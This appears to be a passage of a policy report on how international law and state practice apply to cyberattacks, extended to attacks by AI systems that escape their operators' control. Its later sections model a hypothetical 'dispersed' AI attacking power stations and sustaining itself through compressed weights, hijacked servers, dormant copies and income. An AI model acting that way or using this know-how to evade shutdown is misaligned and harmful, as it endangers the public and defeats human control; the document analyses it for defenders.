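The International Court of Justice ruled in 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, and that their "scale and effects" distinguish them from lesser incidents. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which a group of international lawyers set out how existing law applies to cyber operations, adopts the same test. The manual isn't binding, and NATO, whose cyber defence centre in Estonia convened the group, has never made it official policy, but governments and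 scholars use it as a starting point.

Under this test, a cyberattack qualifies if its results resemble those of an attack with ordinary weapons. The experts agreed that an operation that kills or seriously injures a number of people, or does significant physical damage, would qualify, but espionage, theft and brief interruptions of non-essential services would not. They also counted foreseeable indirect effects, such as illness caused by sabotaging a water treatment plant.

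The experts disagreed about whether a cyber operation that causes severe harm but no physical damage could be an armed attack. Some thought that crashing a major stock exchange could qualify, while others regarded financial loss as insufficient. They were also divided on severe but non-destructive attacks on critical infrastructure, such as one that causes a long blackout. In 2019, France's defence ministry announced that considerable economic damage could be enough. The United States has long rejected the distinction between a use of force and an armed attack, and claims a right of self-defence against any illegal use of force.

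The attack on the Polish heat plant would clearly fall short of an armed attack, since the operators restored the plant and no customer lost heat. The power stations in the imagined case are harder to judge. Most lawyers probably wouldn't consider a day without electricity an armed attack, but they probably would if the outage lasted a week in winter and people died in hospitals and unheated homes. The Tallinn experts also accepted that a defender may add up smaller operations if they form a related series by the same attacker or by attackers acting together. This is close to NATO's 2021 position and gives Harding part of what she wants.

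### What a state may do in reply

Even after an armed attack, the defender may use only as much force as it needs. Necessity requires that nothing milder would work. The defender could not lawfully bomb the attacker's computers if engineers were about to lock the attacker out, or if the local utility had agreed to cut power to those computers. Proportionality limits the force to what it takes to stop the attack or prevent the next part of it. The reply doesn't have to be in kind, and the Tallinn experts were explicit that a state may answer a cyber armed attack with physical weapons. The defender must also report its actions to the Security Council.

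Horizontal escalation is hard to justify under these rules. The US Navy attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf in 1987, after a missile hit an American-flagged tanker, and again in 1988, after a mine damaged an American warship. In 2003 the International Court of Justice rejected the American claim of self-defence because it found insufficient evidence that Iran was responsible. It also noted that the United States had never complained to Iran about military activity on the platforms, and that American forces had attacked one of them as a "target of opportunity". A government that bombed an opponent's port because it couldn't reach the opponent's hackers would have the same difficulty claiming self-defence.

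The law of self-defence thus gives states much more room to disable an attacker than to punish it. A defender may destroy the computers running an attack if it has no other way to end the attack, but it may not destroy something else to make the attacker regret it, because international law forbids armed reprisals. But the official threats are largely about punishment. NATO promised in 2021 to "impose costs", and the White House wants aggressors to face greater consequences. States can carry out such threats lawfully, but mostly by means short of force.

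Some of those means need no special justification. A state may expel diplomats, end voluntary aid or refuse visas whenever it likes, because it has no legal duty to do otherwise. Lawyers call such acts retorsion, and the term also covers many sanctions.

A countermeasure is different because it would normally be unlawful. For example, a state might suspend an aviation treaty, or hack into the other government's servers to shut down an attack. Under the rules the UN's International Law Commission drew up in 2001, it may do this only in response to another state's unlawful act, and only to make that state stop or repair the harm. It must normally first demand that the other state stop, though it can skip some formalities in an emergency. The measure can't involve force, and it must be proportionate to the injury and as reversible as possible. The state must end it once the other state complies.

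A countermeasure doesn't have to be in kind, so a state may answer hacking with trade restrictions. But the Commission observed that a countermeasure is easier to defend as necessary and proportionate when it concerns the obligation that was breached or a closely related one. This is a weak legal parallel to Schelling's preference for punishments that resemble the offence.

Harding's advice to act before being certain is legally risky when the response is a countermeasure. A state that takes countermeasures against the wrong government has itself broken the law, even if the mistake was honest. Retorsion carries no such legal risk, so it is the safest choice for a government that is fairly sure who was responsible but can't prove it.

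### The law and the three attackers

Existing rules cover state-directed AI attacks well. A government that attacks with AI is responsible for the results much as it would be with any other weapon, and if it uses a private company, it is responsible for what the company does on its instructions. Depending on the damage, the defender may respond with retorsion, countermeasures or force in self-defence. If the AI did more than its commanders intended, for instance by spreading from a military network to hospitals, the state would probably still be responsible, as it is for soldiers who exceed their orders. No court has yet had to decide this.

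If a hosted AI runs on computers in the defender's own territory, international law is barely relevant. The government can use its own courts, police and emergency powers, and it can have the electricity cut off without having to justify this as self-defence.

If the attack comes from abroad, the defender has to ask what the government there has done. When a company loses control of its AI, the resulting attack isn't automatically an act of the state where the company operates, but it can become one if the government adopts it as its own. In 1979 Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, apparently without orders. The International Court of Justice held that the occupation became an act of the Iranian state when Iran's leaders endorsed it and kept it going. A government that deliberately kept a runaway AI system running because it liked the results could be held responsible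 in the same way.

When a dispersed AI attacks, the defender has no state to blame, at least at first. The defender therefore can't use countermeasures, which require an unlawful act by a state. It may not be able to claim self-defence either, because lawyers disagree about whether that right applies against attackers that aren't states. Copies of the AI may also be in dozens of countries, and the defender needs a legal basis for acting in each of them.

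### An AI on another state's territory

The simplest legal basis for a raid is the host government's consent. If that government agrees to the raid or carries it out itself, the defender doesn't violate its sovereignty. Consent may be easier to get for a raid against an AI than for one against human hackers, since a government that protects a useful criminal gang might be less willing to protect an AI that could attack it next. But it could also refuse because it doubts the evidence, depends on the data centre or hopes to capture the system.

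The host state may have a duty to act in any case. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid them, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. The court said a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used to violate other states' rights. The Tallinn experts applied this duty, known as due diligence, to cyber operations with serious consequences, including those of private groups. They concluded that a state that knows of such an operation must do what is feasible to stop it.

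Under the duty of due diligence, a state can breach the law by failing to stop a private attack from its territory. If the attacker's computers are in a rented hall abroad, and the host government has seen the evidence but won't disconnect them, the defender could take countermeasures against that government, such as suspending a trade agreement or entering the hall's network to shut the system down. It couldn't use force on this ground. The response would also have to be proportionate to the host's failure to act, which may be a lesser wrong than the attack itself.

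The duty has two weaknesses, however. It requires knowledge, and most of the Tallinn experts thought it didn't oblige states to monitor their networks, so a host state that has noticed nothing hasn't broken it. Governments also disagree on whether it binds them in cyberspace. In 2011 the White House listed "cybersecurity due diligence" as an emerging norm, describing it as a responsibility to secure national systems against damage or misuse. Britain has since argued that there isn't enough state practice to establish a binding rule specific to cyberspace.

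Some states claim that, under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, a state under armed attack from a group on foreign soil may use force there if the host state won't or can't stop the group. Supporters often trace the idea to 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. In the correspondence that followed, the American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, insisted that such an act was justified only if the need for self-defence was "instant, overwhelming", and left no choice of means. From 2014, the United States and several allies relied on the doctrine to justify bombing the jihadist group Islamic State in Syria without the Syrian government's consent.

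Opponents of the doctrine, including Mexico and Brazil, object that it lets a powerful state decide for itself that a weaker one has failed. They also doubt that the Charter allows self-defence against a group that no state controls. The International Court of Justice has given them some support without settling the matter. Germany accepts that non-state groups can commit armed attacks. France generally requires a link to a state, but made an exception for Islamic State because it resembled a state. A majority of the Tallinn experts accepted the doctrine as applied to organised groups of people.

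The law of self-defense would be even harder to apply to an AI that nobody directs. The UN Charter refers to an armed attack without specifying who must commit it, and a blackout is equally deadly whether or not anyone ordered it. But a court may see the harm done by an out-of-control system as more like an industrial accident than an armed attack.

The "unable" test also fits a dispersed AI poorly. If the most advanced countries can't clear the copies from their own networks, nearly every country is unable, including the one that wants to strike. A literal reading of the doctrine would let each victim claim a right to strike almost anywhere, though necessity would still rule out a strike that left enough copies running elsewhere to continue the attack.

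The plea of necessity may suit responses to AI-run attacks better, because it doesn't require an attacker or proof that any state did wrong. It excuses an otherwise unlawful act if the act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger and doesn't seriously harm another state's essential interests. This plea is separate from the necessity requirement in self-defence. The International Law Commission's examples include the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British territorial waters. After other measures failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested.

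A defender could use this plea to justify hacking into foreign machines and deleting an AI's copies, even if the machines' owners and governments had done nothing wrong. It is disputed whether the plea could ever justify force on another state's territory, and the Tallinn experts didn't agree. The *Torrey Canyon* was an abandoned wreck at sea, whereas a working data centre in a foreign city has people inside and other customers, which may include hospitals and banks.

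## How have governments answered cyberattacks in practice?

Most of these legal arguments are untested, because governments have almost never answered a cyberattack with force. They usually accuse someone publicly and then impose sanctions, expel diplomats or bring criminal charges, often months after the damage. The two best-known military strikes on hackers happened in wars that had started for other reasons.

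### Sanctions and expulsions

In November 2014, hackers disabled thousands of computers at Sony Pictures, an American film studio, and published its employees' emails and several unreleased films. They also threatened cinemas that planned to show *The Interview*, a comedy about assassinating North Korea's leader. The FBI blamed North Korea within a month. On 2 January 2015 the Obama administration imposed sanctions on three North Korean organisations and ten individuals, without claiming that the ten had taken part in the attack. North Korea was already under heavy sanctions, so new ones could do little further harm, and its hackers continued their attacks. American investigators later blamed them for stealing $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, and for WannaCry, a self-spreading program that disrupted British hospitals in 2017.

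Russia's interference in the 2016 American election did no physical damage, and the dispute that followed grew but stayed diplomatic. Russian military intelligence stole emails from the Democratic Party and from the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign, and WikiLeaks published many of them before the vote. On 29 December, seven weeks after the election, Obama expelled 35 Russian officials, closed two Russian estates in Maryland and New York, and sanctioned two Russian intelligence services. Vladimir Putin waited until the following summer, when Congress was approving further sanctions, and then ordered the United States to cut its diplomatic staff in Russia by 755.

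In June 2017 the same Russian service released NotPetya, a program that looked like ransomware but destroyed data. Its target was Ukraine, which Russia had been fighting since 2014, but it spread to companies around the world, and the White House later put the damage at about $10 billion. The US and British governments blamed Russia in February 2018, and the US Treasury announced sanctions in March. It's hard to believe that Western governments would have waited eight months and then only imposed sanctions if Russian missiles had done the same damage to their companies.

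Albania went furthest diplomatically. On 15 July 2022, Iranian hackers who had been inside its government's networks for about 14 months shut down websites and online services that Albanians needed for ordinary paperwork, apparently because Albania shelters the MEK, an Iranian opposition group. On 7 September, Prime Minister Edi Rama broke off relations and gave Iran's diplomats 24 hours to leave, probably the first time a state had done this over a cyberattack. Rama considered asking NATO to invoke Article 5 but decided against it. On 9 September, the United States sanctioned Iran's intelligence ministry. Within days, hackers also attacked the computers Albania's police use at the borders.

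European governments have since responded in much the same way. In July 2025 Britain sanctioned 18 Russian military intelligence officers for hacking campaigns that went back years. In December 2025 Germany summoned the Russian ambassador over a cyberattack on its air traffic control company about 16 months earlier.

None of these governments was fighting the attacker at the time, and none of their responses stopped the hacking. The responses may still have deterred some attacks, which nobody can count. Governments may also have retaliated in secret. For example, North Korea's internet connection failed for several hours in December 2014, and the United States never said whether it was responsible. Cyber responses are much easier to hide than sanctions or bombs, so the public record probably overstates the share of responses that go beyond cyberspace.

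### Strikes on hackers

Junaid Hussain, a 21-year-old from Birmingham, had moved to Syria to hack and recruit for Islamic State. In August 2015 he publicised the personal details of about 1,300 American soldiers and officials and encouraged the group's supporters to attack them. An American drone killed him in Raqqa on 24 August. By then the United States had been bombing Islamic State in Syria for almost a year. Hussain had also been in contact with one of the gunmen who attacked an event in Texas that May, and his recruiting probably mattered at least as much as his hacking in the decision to kill him. The Americans killed his successor, Siful Sujan, in December.

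On 5 May 2019, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas's cyber operators. Israel said it had already blocked their attack by technical means, so the strike didn't end an attack in progress, though it may have prevented the next one. Israel gave few details of what the operators had tried to do. The strike came during a weekend in which militants in Gaza fired hundreds of rockets at Israel and Israeli forces bombed hundreds of targets.

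Both strikes were attempts to disable people who could hack for the enemy, and had little to do with the attackers' governments or bank accounts. These people were in a known place that aircraft could reach. Each state was already bombing that enemy, so neither had to start a war or send aircraft somewhere new to reach them. The strikes show that a government will treat hackers as military targets once it is at war, but they are very little evidence of whether it would start a war because of hacking.

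### Hacking as the milder reply

Governments have often answered physical force with cyberattacks. The American political scientists Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano give several examples in *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (Atlantic Council, 2019). When Turkey shot down a Russian jet in November 2015, Russia responded with economic threats and with attacks that flooded Turkish websites with traffic. When Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off an air strike and approved a cyberattack on a database that Iran used to plan attacks on oil tankers.

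Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, had a similar purpose. Lindsay and Gartzke describe it as an attempt to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme without starting a war. In each of these cases, the attacker chose a digital attack because it was milder than the alternative.

In the 2026 war with Iran, by contrast, the reported intrusions into American infrastructure and the suspected Iranian attack on the British power plant came after the fighting had begun. The hacking added targets to an existing war, including some in a third country. NATO has never invoked Article 5 over a cyberattack, including those on Poland and Albania.

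### What the incident counts show

Erica Lonergan writes for the Atlantic Council that practitioners and academics had mostly assumed cyber operations were dangerously escalatory, and that this consensus has only recently begun to shift, largely because of academic research.

Valeriano and another political scientist, Ryan Maness, did much of the counting. They studied pairs of rival states, whose incidents would be expected to escalate most easily. Of 126 such pairs between 2001 and 2011, only 20 had hacked each other, in about 110 known incidents. Later versions of their dataset run to 2020 and contain more than 400 incidents. *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (Valeriano and Jensen, 2019) argues for American restraint using the same kind of evidence.

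Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov studied the war in eastern Ukraine, where escalation would have been easy. They compared more than 1,800 cyberattacks with daily records of the fighting and found no measurable effect on the violence.

*Hacking back may be less risky than we thought* (Marks, 2019) reported in October 2019 that two recent studies had found that countries extremely rarely intensify a cyber conflict, let alone turn it into a military one. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) similarly summarizes academic work using data, surveys and simulations as showing little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation, in peacetime or in war. It also warns of a case that the data may not contain, in which a state finds an intruder in its networks during a crisis, mistakes spying for preparations to attack, and strikes first.

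These counts include only incidents that became public, almost none of which killed anyone. They are good evidence about the kind of hacking states have done so far, but Valeriano himself cautioned in *Managing Escalation Under Layered Cyber Deterrence* (2020) that specialists know very little about how conflicts in cyberspace escalate.

### What people say they would do

Experiments have filled some of this gap. *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Schneider, 2018) describes one that closely resembles the power-station example. Schneider and Sarah Kreps, who published the study in 2019, told Americans about an attack on a US power plant. Nine scenarios paired each means of attack (a cyberattack, conventional weapons or a nuclear weapon) with each result (economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout). The researchers could then compare participants' support for retaliatory air strikes across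 the scenarios.

The design separates the harm an attack causes from the means used to cause it, which usually go together. People were less willing to bomb the attacker after a cyberattack that killed people than after a missile strike that killed people, so they were not responding to the harm alone. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later survey study, summarizes the finding as lower public support for retaliation against a cyber operation than against a physical attack with the same effects.

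Jensen and Valeriano surveyed about 1,000 adults each in the United States, Russia and Israel between December 2018 and January 2019. They asked participants to advise one of two imaginary nuclear-armed rivals in a territorial dispute, and varied whether participants read that a cyber incident had triggered the crisis and whether they could choose cyber responses. Of the 2,993 people who gave usable answers, only about 10 per cent wanted to escalate. The rest divided almost evenly between calming the crisis and responding in proportion.

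Participants' nationality made more difference than whether the crisis had a digital cause or whether they had digital options. Within each country, the share choosing escalation hardly changed across these conditions; among Americans, it stayed between 8 and 11 per cent. Overall, almost 16 per cent of Russians chose escalation, compared with 10 per cent of Americans and under 6 per cent of Israelis. Support for aggressive action was somewhat higher in an earlier survey of 800 people, reported in The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018). About 52 per cent chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent preferred minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 per cent wanted an escalatory offensive response.

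Jensen and Valeriano concluded that cyber operations offer states a way out of a crisis, but their data support the weaker claim that such operations don't make people more warlike. About 53 per cent of Russian participants with cyber options chose de-escalation, compared with about 49 per cent of those without, but with 500 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance.

A larger effect appeared among people who chose a proportional response. About 37 per cent of them wanted a show of military force when they had no cyber options, compared with 24 per cent when they did. Support for sanctions on individuals also fell from 37 per cent to 24, so cyber options may not have replaced military force in particular. Adding more options may have reduced support for each of the existing ones.

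The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, also published by the Institute for Defense Analyses, argues more broadly that the claims that cyber operations calm crises are extrapolations, because the studies behind them weren't designed to test for that effect. It also stresses that no one has yet seen such operations in a military crisis between nuclear-armed equals. Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt (2024), in *How Cyber Operations can Reduce Escalation Pressures*, have since defended the claims with evidence from an experimental wargame.

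### What players do in wargames

People answer a survey alone and in minutes, whereas governments decide in groups and under pressure. Wargames recreate those conditions somewhat better. Schneider analysed official American games played between 2011 and 2016 and found that participants used offensive cyber weapons only after conventional strikes had begun, partly because they feared that hacking could lead to nuclear war.

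She then ran a larger game of her own, reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023). Its 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country. In the first crisis, a neighbour of equal strength stirs up a revolt and takes over a disputed region. In the second, it invades and prepares its nuclear forces. The researchers gave some teams an "exploit", a secret way to temporarily stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons. They told some teams that they had a vulnerability, meaning the neighbour could do the same to them. Other teams had both or neither.

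No team used a nuclear weapon in the first crisis, and 9 per cent of teams did in the second.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Players with only a vulnerability mostly became more careful, and about 60 per cent of them said in the first crisis that it had restrained their nuclear use. Many theorists had expected the opposite, reasoning much as Posen did about Soviet fears of losing the ability to retaliate. The teams that thought they had the upper hand escalated furthest. In the second crisis, 82 per cent of the teams with only an exploit used it, and many planned air or naval strikes on the neighbour's nuclear forces while those forces were cut off. Some players saw the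 hacking itself as less escalatory than other options because it was covert.

Players also trusted their own exploit much more than they feared the enemy's, although the researchers had described both in almost the same words. More than 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans.

Each group had fewer than 30 teams, so 21 per cent is only about half a dozen, and the exploit was designed to be more powerful than any that a government is likely to have. Even so, the result fits poorly with the idea that the side losing a digital contest will move it elsewhere, because in these games the teams with a digital advantage did that and the teams with only a weakness held back. The comparison isn't exact, because the vulnerable teams feared an attack that had not yet happened, whereas the engineers at the power stations would already be under attack.

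Some teams dangerously tried to offset the vulnerability by letting junior commanders launch nuclear weapons or by automating the launch. Schneider now distinguishes deliberate, inadvertent and accidental routes from hacking to nuclear war, according to *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (Texas National Security Review, 2026). Automating launch to make a deliberate first strike less tempting makes an accident more likely.

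None of these games shows a threat deterring an attack, which is the hardest thing to observe. In *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, Booth and Reddie (2026) describe Tantalus, a game they built to observe this. Each player chooses an action, hears the other players' threats, and may then change the plan before it takes effect. A player who drops a planned attack after hearing a threat has visibly been deterred. Over 394 games with 1,090 players, the designers could compare what people did with what they had planned, though this method can't show that presidents would behave the same way.

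### Why have governments held back?

The simplest explanation is that cyberattacks have done too little harm to be worth a war. Erica Borghard (now Lonergan) and Shawn Lonergan develop this explanation in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*. A government that wants to retaliate with a cyberattack may have no suitable weapon ready, because getting into a particular network takes time. Even with one, it can't be sure of the effect, which is often small. It may also hesitate to use up access it values for spying. A response outside cyberspace avoids these problems but is rarely worth the risks when the original damage was modest.

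NotPetya fits this explanation only partly, because $10 billion is a large loss. But the loss was spread over many companies and several years, and no one died.

Doubt about the culprit is a second possible explanation. *Responding to Uncertainty* argues that an attack's covertness, which includes the certainty and timing of attribution, matters more than its means or effects. Participants in the Kreps and Schneider study might have opposed air strikes because they assumed that a government could never be quite sure who had hacked the plant. Doubt can't explain every case, though. By early 2018 the American and British governments were confident enough to accuse Russia by name over NotPetya, and they still chose sanctions. Delay may matter more, because by the time a government has finished its investigation, the companies have usually restored their systems and the public has stopped paying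 attention.

Kreps and Schneider suggested that people also have a psychological "firebreak", a line in their minds between digital and physical attacks, like the one between conventional and nuclear weapons. According to The World's *Ladder Theory Part II* (2022), Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave later surveyed people and found no sharp line between severe and less severe attacks. Support for harsher retaliation rose steadily with the perceived severity of the attack, though people generally preferred to retaliate through cyberspace. The two findings are compatible because people may react less strongly to hacking than to bombing at every level of harm, but still want to answer hacking with bombs if the harm is great enough.

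The Lonergans give another explanation in their 2023 book, *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*. They argue that leaders often choose cyber operations because they want to avoid war. A cyber operation lets leaders show critics at home that they have acted, while showing the opponent that the response could have been harsher. Trump's choice in June 2019 is an example.

The restraint seen after cyberattacks may be partly a selection effect. Many of the recorded attacks came from governments that wanted to avoid war, against opponents who mostly understood this. If so, the calm that followed owed as much to both sides' intentions as to the use of computers.

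The explanations lead to different expectations about AI. If governments have held back because attacks did too little harm, they will stop holding back once an attack does enough. If doubt or delay has held them back, they may hesitate even after a disaster. A firebreak would make people slower to use force against any digital attacker. The Lonergans' explanation applies well to a state-directed AI attack but poorly to a hosted or dispersed AI, because an AI acting on nobody's orders has not chosen hacking to avoid a war, and a defender couldn't rely on it to understand a mild reply.

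### Does disrupting attackers bring stability?

Since 2018, US Cyber Command has worked continuously against foreign hackers, often inside their own networks, rather than waiting to respond to attacks. This policy, called persistent engagement, is meant to make cyberspace more stable. Michael Fischerkeller, Richard Harknett and other scholars behind the policy argue that rivals in constant contact will gradually learn each other's limits and settle into an "agreed competition" short of war.

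In *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, Healey and Snyder (2026) accept that disrupting adversaries may set them back, but think it unlikely to produce long-term stability. They consider the idea daring because it seeks calm through more offensive operations. In *A Rejoinder to Healey and Snyder* (2026), Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Harknett welcome criticism of their theory and point out that it now appears in several countries' cyber strategies and in the FBI's work.

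That shows the theory is influential but doesn't show that it is correct. The dispute depends partly on what counts as stability. Supporters can point out that eight years of persistent engagement have not led to a war over hacking, while critics can point out that serious hacking has continued. There was no such war before 2018 either, so its absence since then is weak evidence that the policy works.

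*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), by Jason Healey and Robert Jervis, explains how both sides might be right at different times. It suggests that in calm periods, cyber operations can act as a "pressure release" for rivals who don't want to fight. In an acute crisis, when war seems likely anyway, states are tempted to use the same capabilities early and by surprise, which could help start the war. Most of the evidence of restraint comes from the calmer periods.

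The narrower part of the dispute may matter more for a defender facing AI, because disruption that only burdens the attacker has to continue indefinitely, and a defender that is losing inside the network may be unable to keep it up.

### An attack that kills many people

No known cyberattack has killed large numbers of people, and the clearest cases of deaths linked to cyberattacks involve single patients. In June 2024, criminals attacked a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals, and one of the hospitals later found that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. Past cases therefore can't show how a government would respond if hackers killed a thousand people in one night.

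The evidence suggests that the public would respond quite differently to a deadly cyberattack. In *Warring from the virtual to the real*, Kreps and Das varied the harm done by an imagined cyberattack and found that American deaths dramatically raised support for retaliatory air strikes, compared with economic damage. Agreement between the political parties on who was responsible also raised support, by less but for a wider range of responses. Leal and Musgrave's rising curve is consistent with this. A firebreak might weaken this reaction but probably wouldn't stop it.

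These are surveys of people with nothing at stake, so the reaction to real deaths could be stronger. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people, and the United States was bombing Afghanistan within four weeks. After bombings at two of its embassies in 1998, it had responded by firing cruise missiles. A forecaster who looked only at America's responses to earlier terrorism would have expected something much smaller than a 20-year war.

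RUSI's *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* examines how Britain and its allies could deter a second attack if a state's hackers had disrupted essential services and put lives at continuing risk. It recommends combining responses in several domains and building them up over time. This approach assumes that the attacker is a government and that the defenders have time to escalate gradually.

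AI could weaken the old patterns in other ways. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects 18 arguments about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in cyberspace, and 48 more about the character of cyber conflict, and considers how AI progress might change each one. The same question applies to Borghard and Lonergan's reasons for restraint. If an AI could break into a new network in minutes, a government would have a weapon whenever it wanted one, and its attacks might do enough damage to make a military reply seem worthwhile.

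Public anger would make governments more likely to use force, but it wouldn't make force more useful. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the United States could attack the Taliban government, which was sheltering the people responsible and refused to hand them over. After a mass killing by a dispersed AI, leaders could face the same demand to strike back but have no government to attack.

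## What does an AI need outside the digital world?

A dispersed AI may have no government behind it, but each copy runs on a machine that somebody owns and electricity that somebody supplies. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, calls such requirements "survival dependencies" and lists five: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. He argues that an AI would need all five to operate worldwide but might keep going in one region with only some of them. His list leaves out money and human helpers, which matter as long as robots can't do most physical jobs.

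### Who controls the supplies

The times below are rough estimates for present-day equipment.

| Need | Who controls it now | How soon its loss takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Installed chips | Data-centre owners, cloud companies, owners of private machines | At once |
| New chips | A few manufacturers, above all TSMC in Taiwan | Months to years |
| Electricity | Utilities, and increasingly the data centres themselves | Seconds, or hours to days with batteries and generators |
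| Cooling | The building's operator, sometimes a water company | Minutes in a crowded hall |
| Network links | Internet providers and cable owners | At once for remote action, though the machine keeps running |
| Repair | Technicians and suppliers of spare parts | Days at a large site, perhaps a year for one server |
| Money | Banks, payment firms, cryptocurrency exchanges | Days to weeks, when bills fall due |
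| People who act for it | The people themselves, their employers and the police | Whenever the next physical job comes up |

Electricity is the need that is hardest to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing hardware at the largest site, which Amazon and Anthropic run at New Carlisle in Indiana, could draw about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. Colossus 2 in Tennessee follows with 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. Cooling comes on top. Epoch AI's usual allowance for a company like Amazon is a fifth more at peak, which would bring New Carlisle to about 1,240 megawatts. (These are estimates of capacity, and a site may draw less.)

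A utility can usually disconnect a data center, but that may change. The developers of the largest proposed AI campuses intend to build and run their own power supply off the public grid, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). A government that wanted to cut the power would then have to go through the company that owns the computers or whoever supplies its fuel.

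Almost all the electricity that chips draw turns into heat, so a large data hall without cooling overheats within minutes and its machines slow or shut down. A single server in a cool room needs little more than its fans. Losing the network, by contrast, stops the attack without stopping the AI. A disconnected copy may keep running for months, but it can't send commands to a power station.

### Training and running

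An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters, or weights. Training, the process that sets these numbers, takes thousands of chips working together, usually for weeks or months. Running the finished model takes far fewer chips.

The French company Mistral AI is a clear example because it lets anyone download the weights of its Large 4 model. According to Gerke's *Large 4*, the company says it trained the model on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors. That is almost a thousand times the four processors of the same generation that it asks for to run a compressed version, according to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*. The previous model was trained on 3,000 processors and can run on a single server, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*.

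The gap probably won't close soon, because developers keep building bigger training sites. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI projected that within two years the largest training run could use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s, which are Nvidia chips from 2022.

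Defenders could keep an AI from producing a much stronger successor by closing every large training site, but existing copies would keep running. Engineers whose power stations are already failing need to stop those copies first.

### How small can a working copy be?

Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) gives the model 1.05 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they take up:

1,050,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 1,050 gigabytes, or 1.05 terabytes

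To run at full speed, the weights have to fit into the memory of specialised chips called accelerators. Nvidia's H200, a common one, has 141 gigabytes, and a standard server holds eight:

8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes

1,128 − 1,050 = 78 gigabytes to spare

The spare 7 per cent has to hold the software and the model's working memory, which grows with every token (a word or part of a word) the model reads or writes. ApX's *Mistral Large 3* puts this growth at 352 kilobytes per token for the previous model. If Large 4 needed the same, 78 gigabytes would hold about 220,000 tokens, or two novels' worth of text, shared among all the tasks the server was handling.

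Even that is optimistic, because ApX counts only nine-tenths of such memory as usable, which would make the weights about 35 gigabytes too large to fit. An operator would probably use newer accelerators with more memory or compress the weights by storing each number less precisely. At roughly four bits per number, the weights take up about 610 gigabytes. According to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026), volunteers have compressed them to 298 gigabytes, and staff at Hugging Face, the site that distributes the model, have run it on one Apple desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory. The model produced about 15 tokens a second, several times faster than a person speaks.

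Lautier cautions that nobody has published measurements of how much ability a model loses under the heaviest compression. Large 4 is also only fifth among downloadable models on the general intelligence index he cites, and the companies with the strongest models don't publish the models' sizes. A copy of one of those models might need several servers, but it would still need far less than a gigawatt.

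A dormant copy needs even less, because the weights fit on an ordinary two-terabyte disk that can sit in a drawer without power. Even if defenders shut down every running copy, a person or program could load the file again.

### Why does scale need many machines?

An AI running on one desktop computer at 15 tokens a second can do the work of perhaps one fast, tireless hacker. It could break into a wind farm's network and wait there. An AI would need many copies working in parallel to attack dozens of power stations at once and respond to every repair within the hour. It would also need spare machines to replace any that defenders find.

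This takes less hardware than the record-breaking sites have. NVIDIA claims that its newer servers can generate more than 5 million tokens a second per megawatt with Mistral Large 3, at 40 tokens a second for each user. That is about 125,000 simultaneous users per megawatt. The figure is the manufacturer's own, and hacking would probably be less efficient, since each copy has to keep long records in memory. But even at a tenth of that figure, a thousandth of New Carlisle's capacity could run more than 10,000 copies.

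A megawatt powers roughly a hundred eight-accelerator servers, at about 10 kilowatts each. Large-scale action therefore seems to need enough specialised equipment to fill a room or a small building. A company or government could easily obtain that much, and an AI could get it by hijacking other people's servers, but a few home computers would provide far less.

Money is also a bigger constraint on many copies than on one. At Mistral's price of $2.10 per million tokens of output, a copy writing 15 tokens a second would cost less than $3 a day, plus a charge for the text it reads. A hundred thousand such copies would cost about $270,000 a day. An AI could pay for one copy with odd jobs or a little fraud, but to run the rest it would need a large income, a rich backer or stolen computing power, which it could lose once the owner checked the bill.

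### Whose machines are they?

A hosted AI depends mainly on one company, which can stop its programs, shut its accounts or switch off the machines. Sometimes a second company can also shut it down. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. If an AI there locked its operator out of the software, the building's owner could still cut the power by hand. A hosted AI is therefore the most exposed of the three attackers, provided that the people who can shut it down want to.

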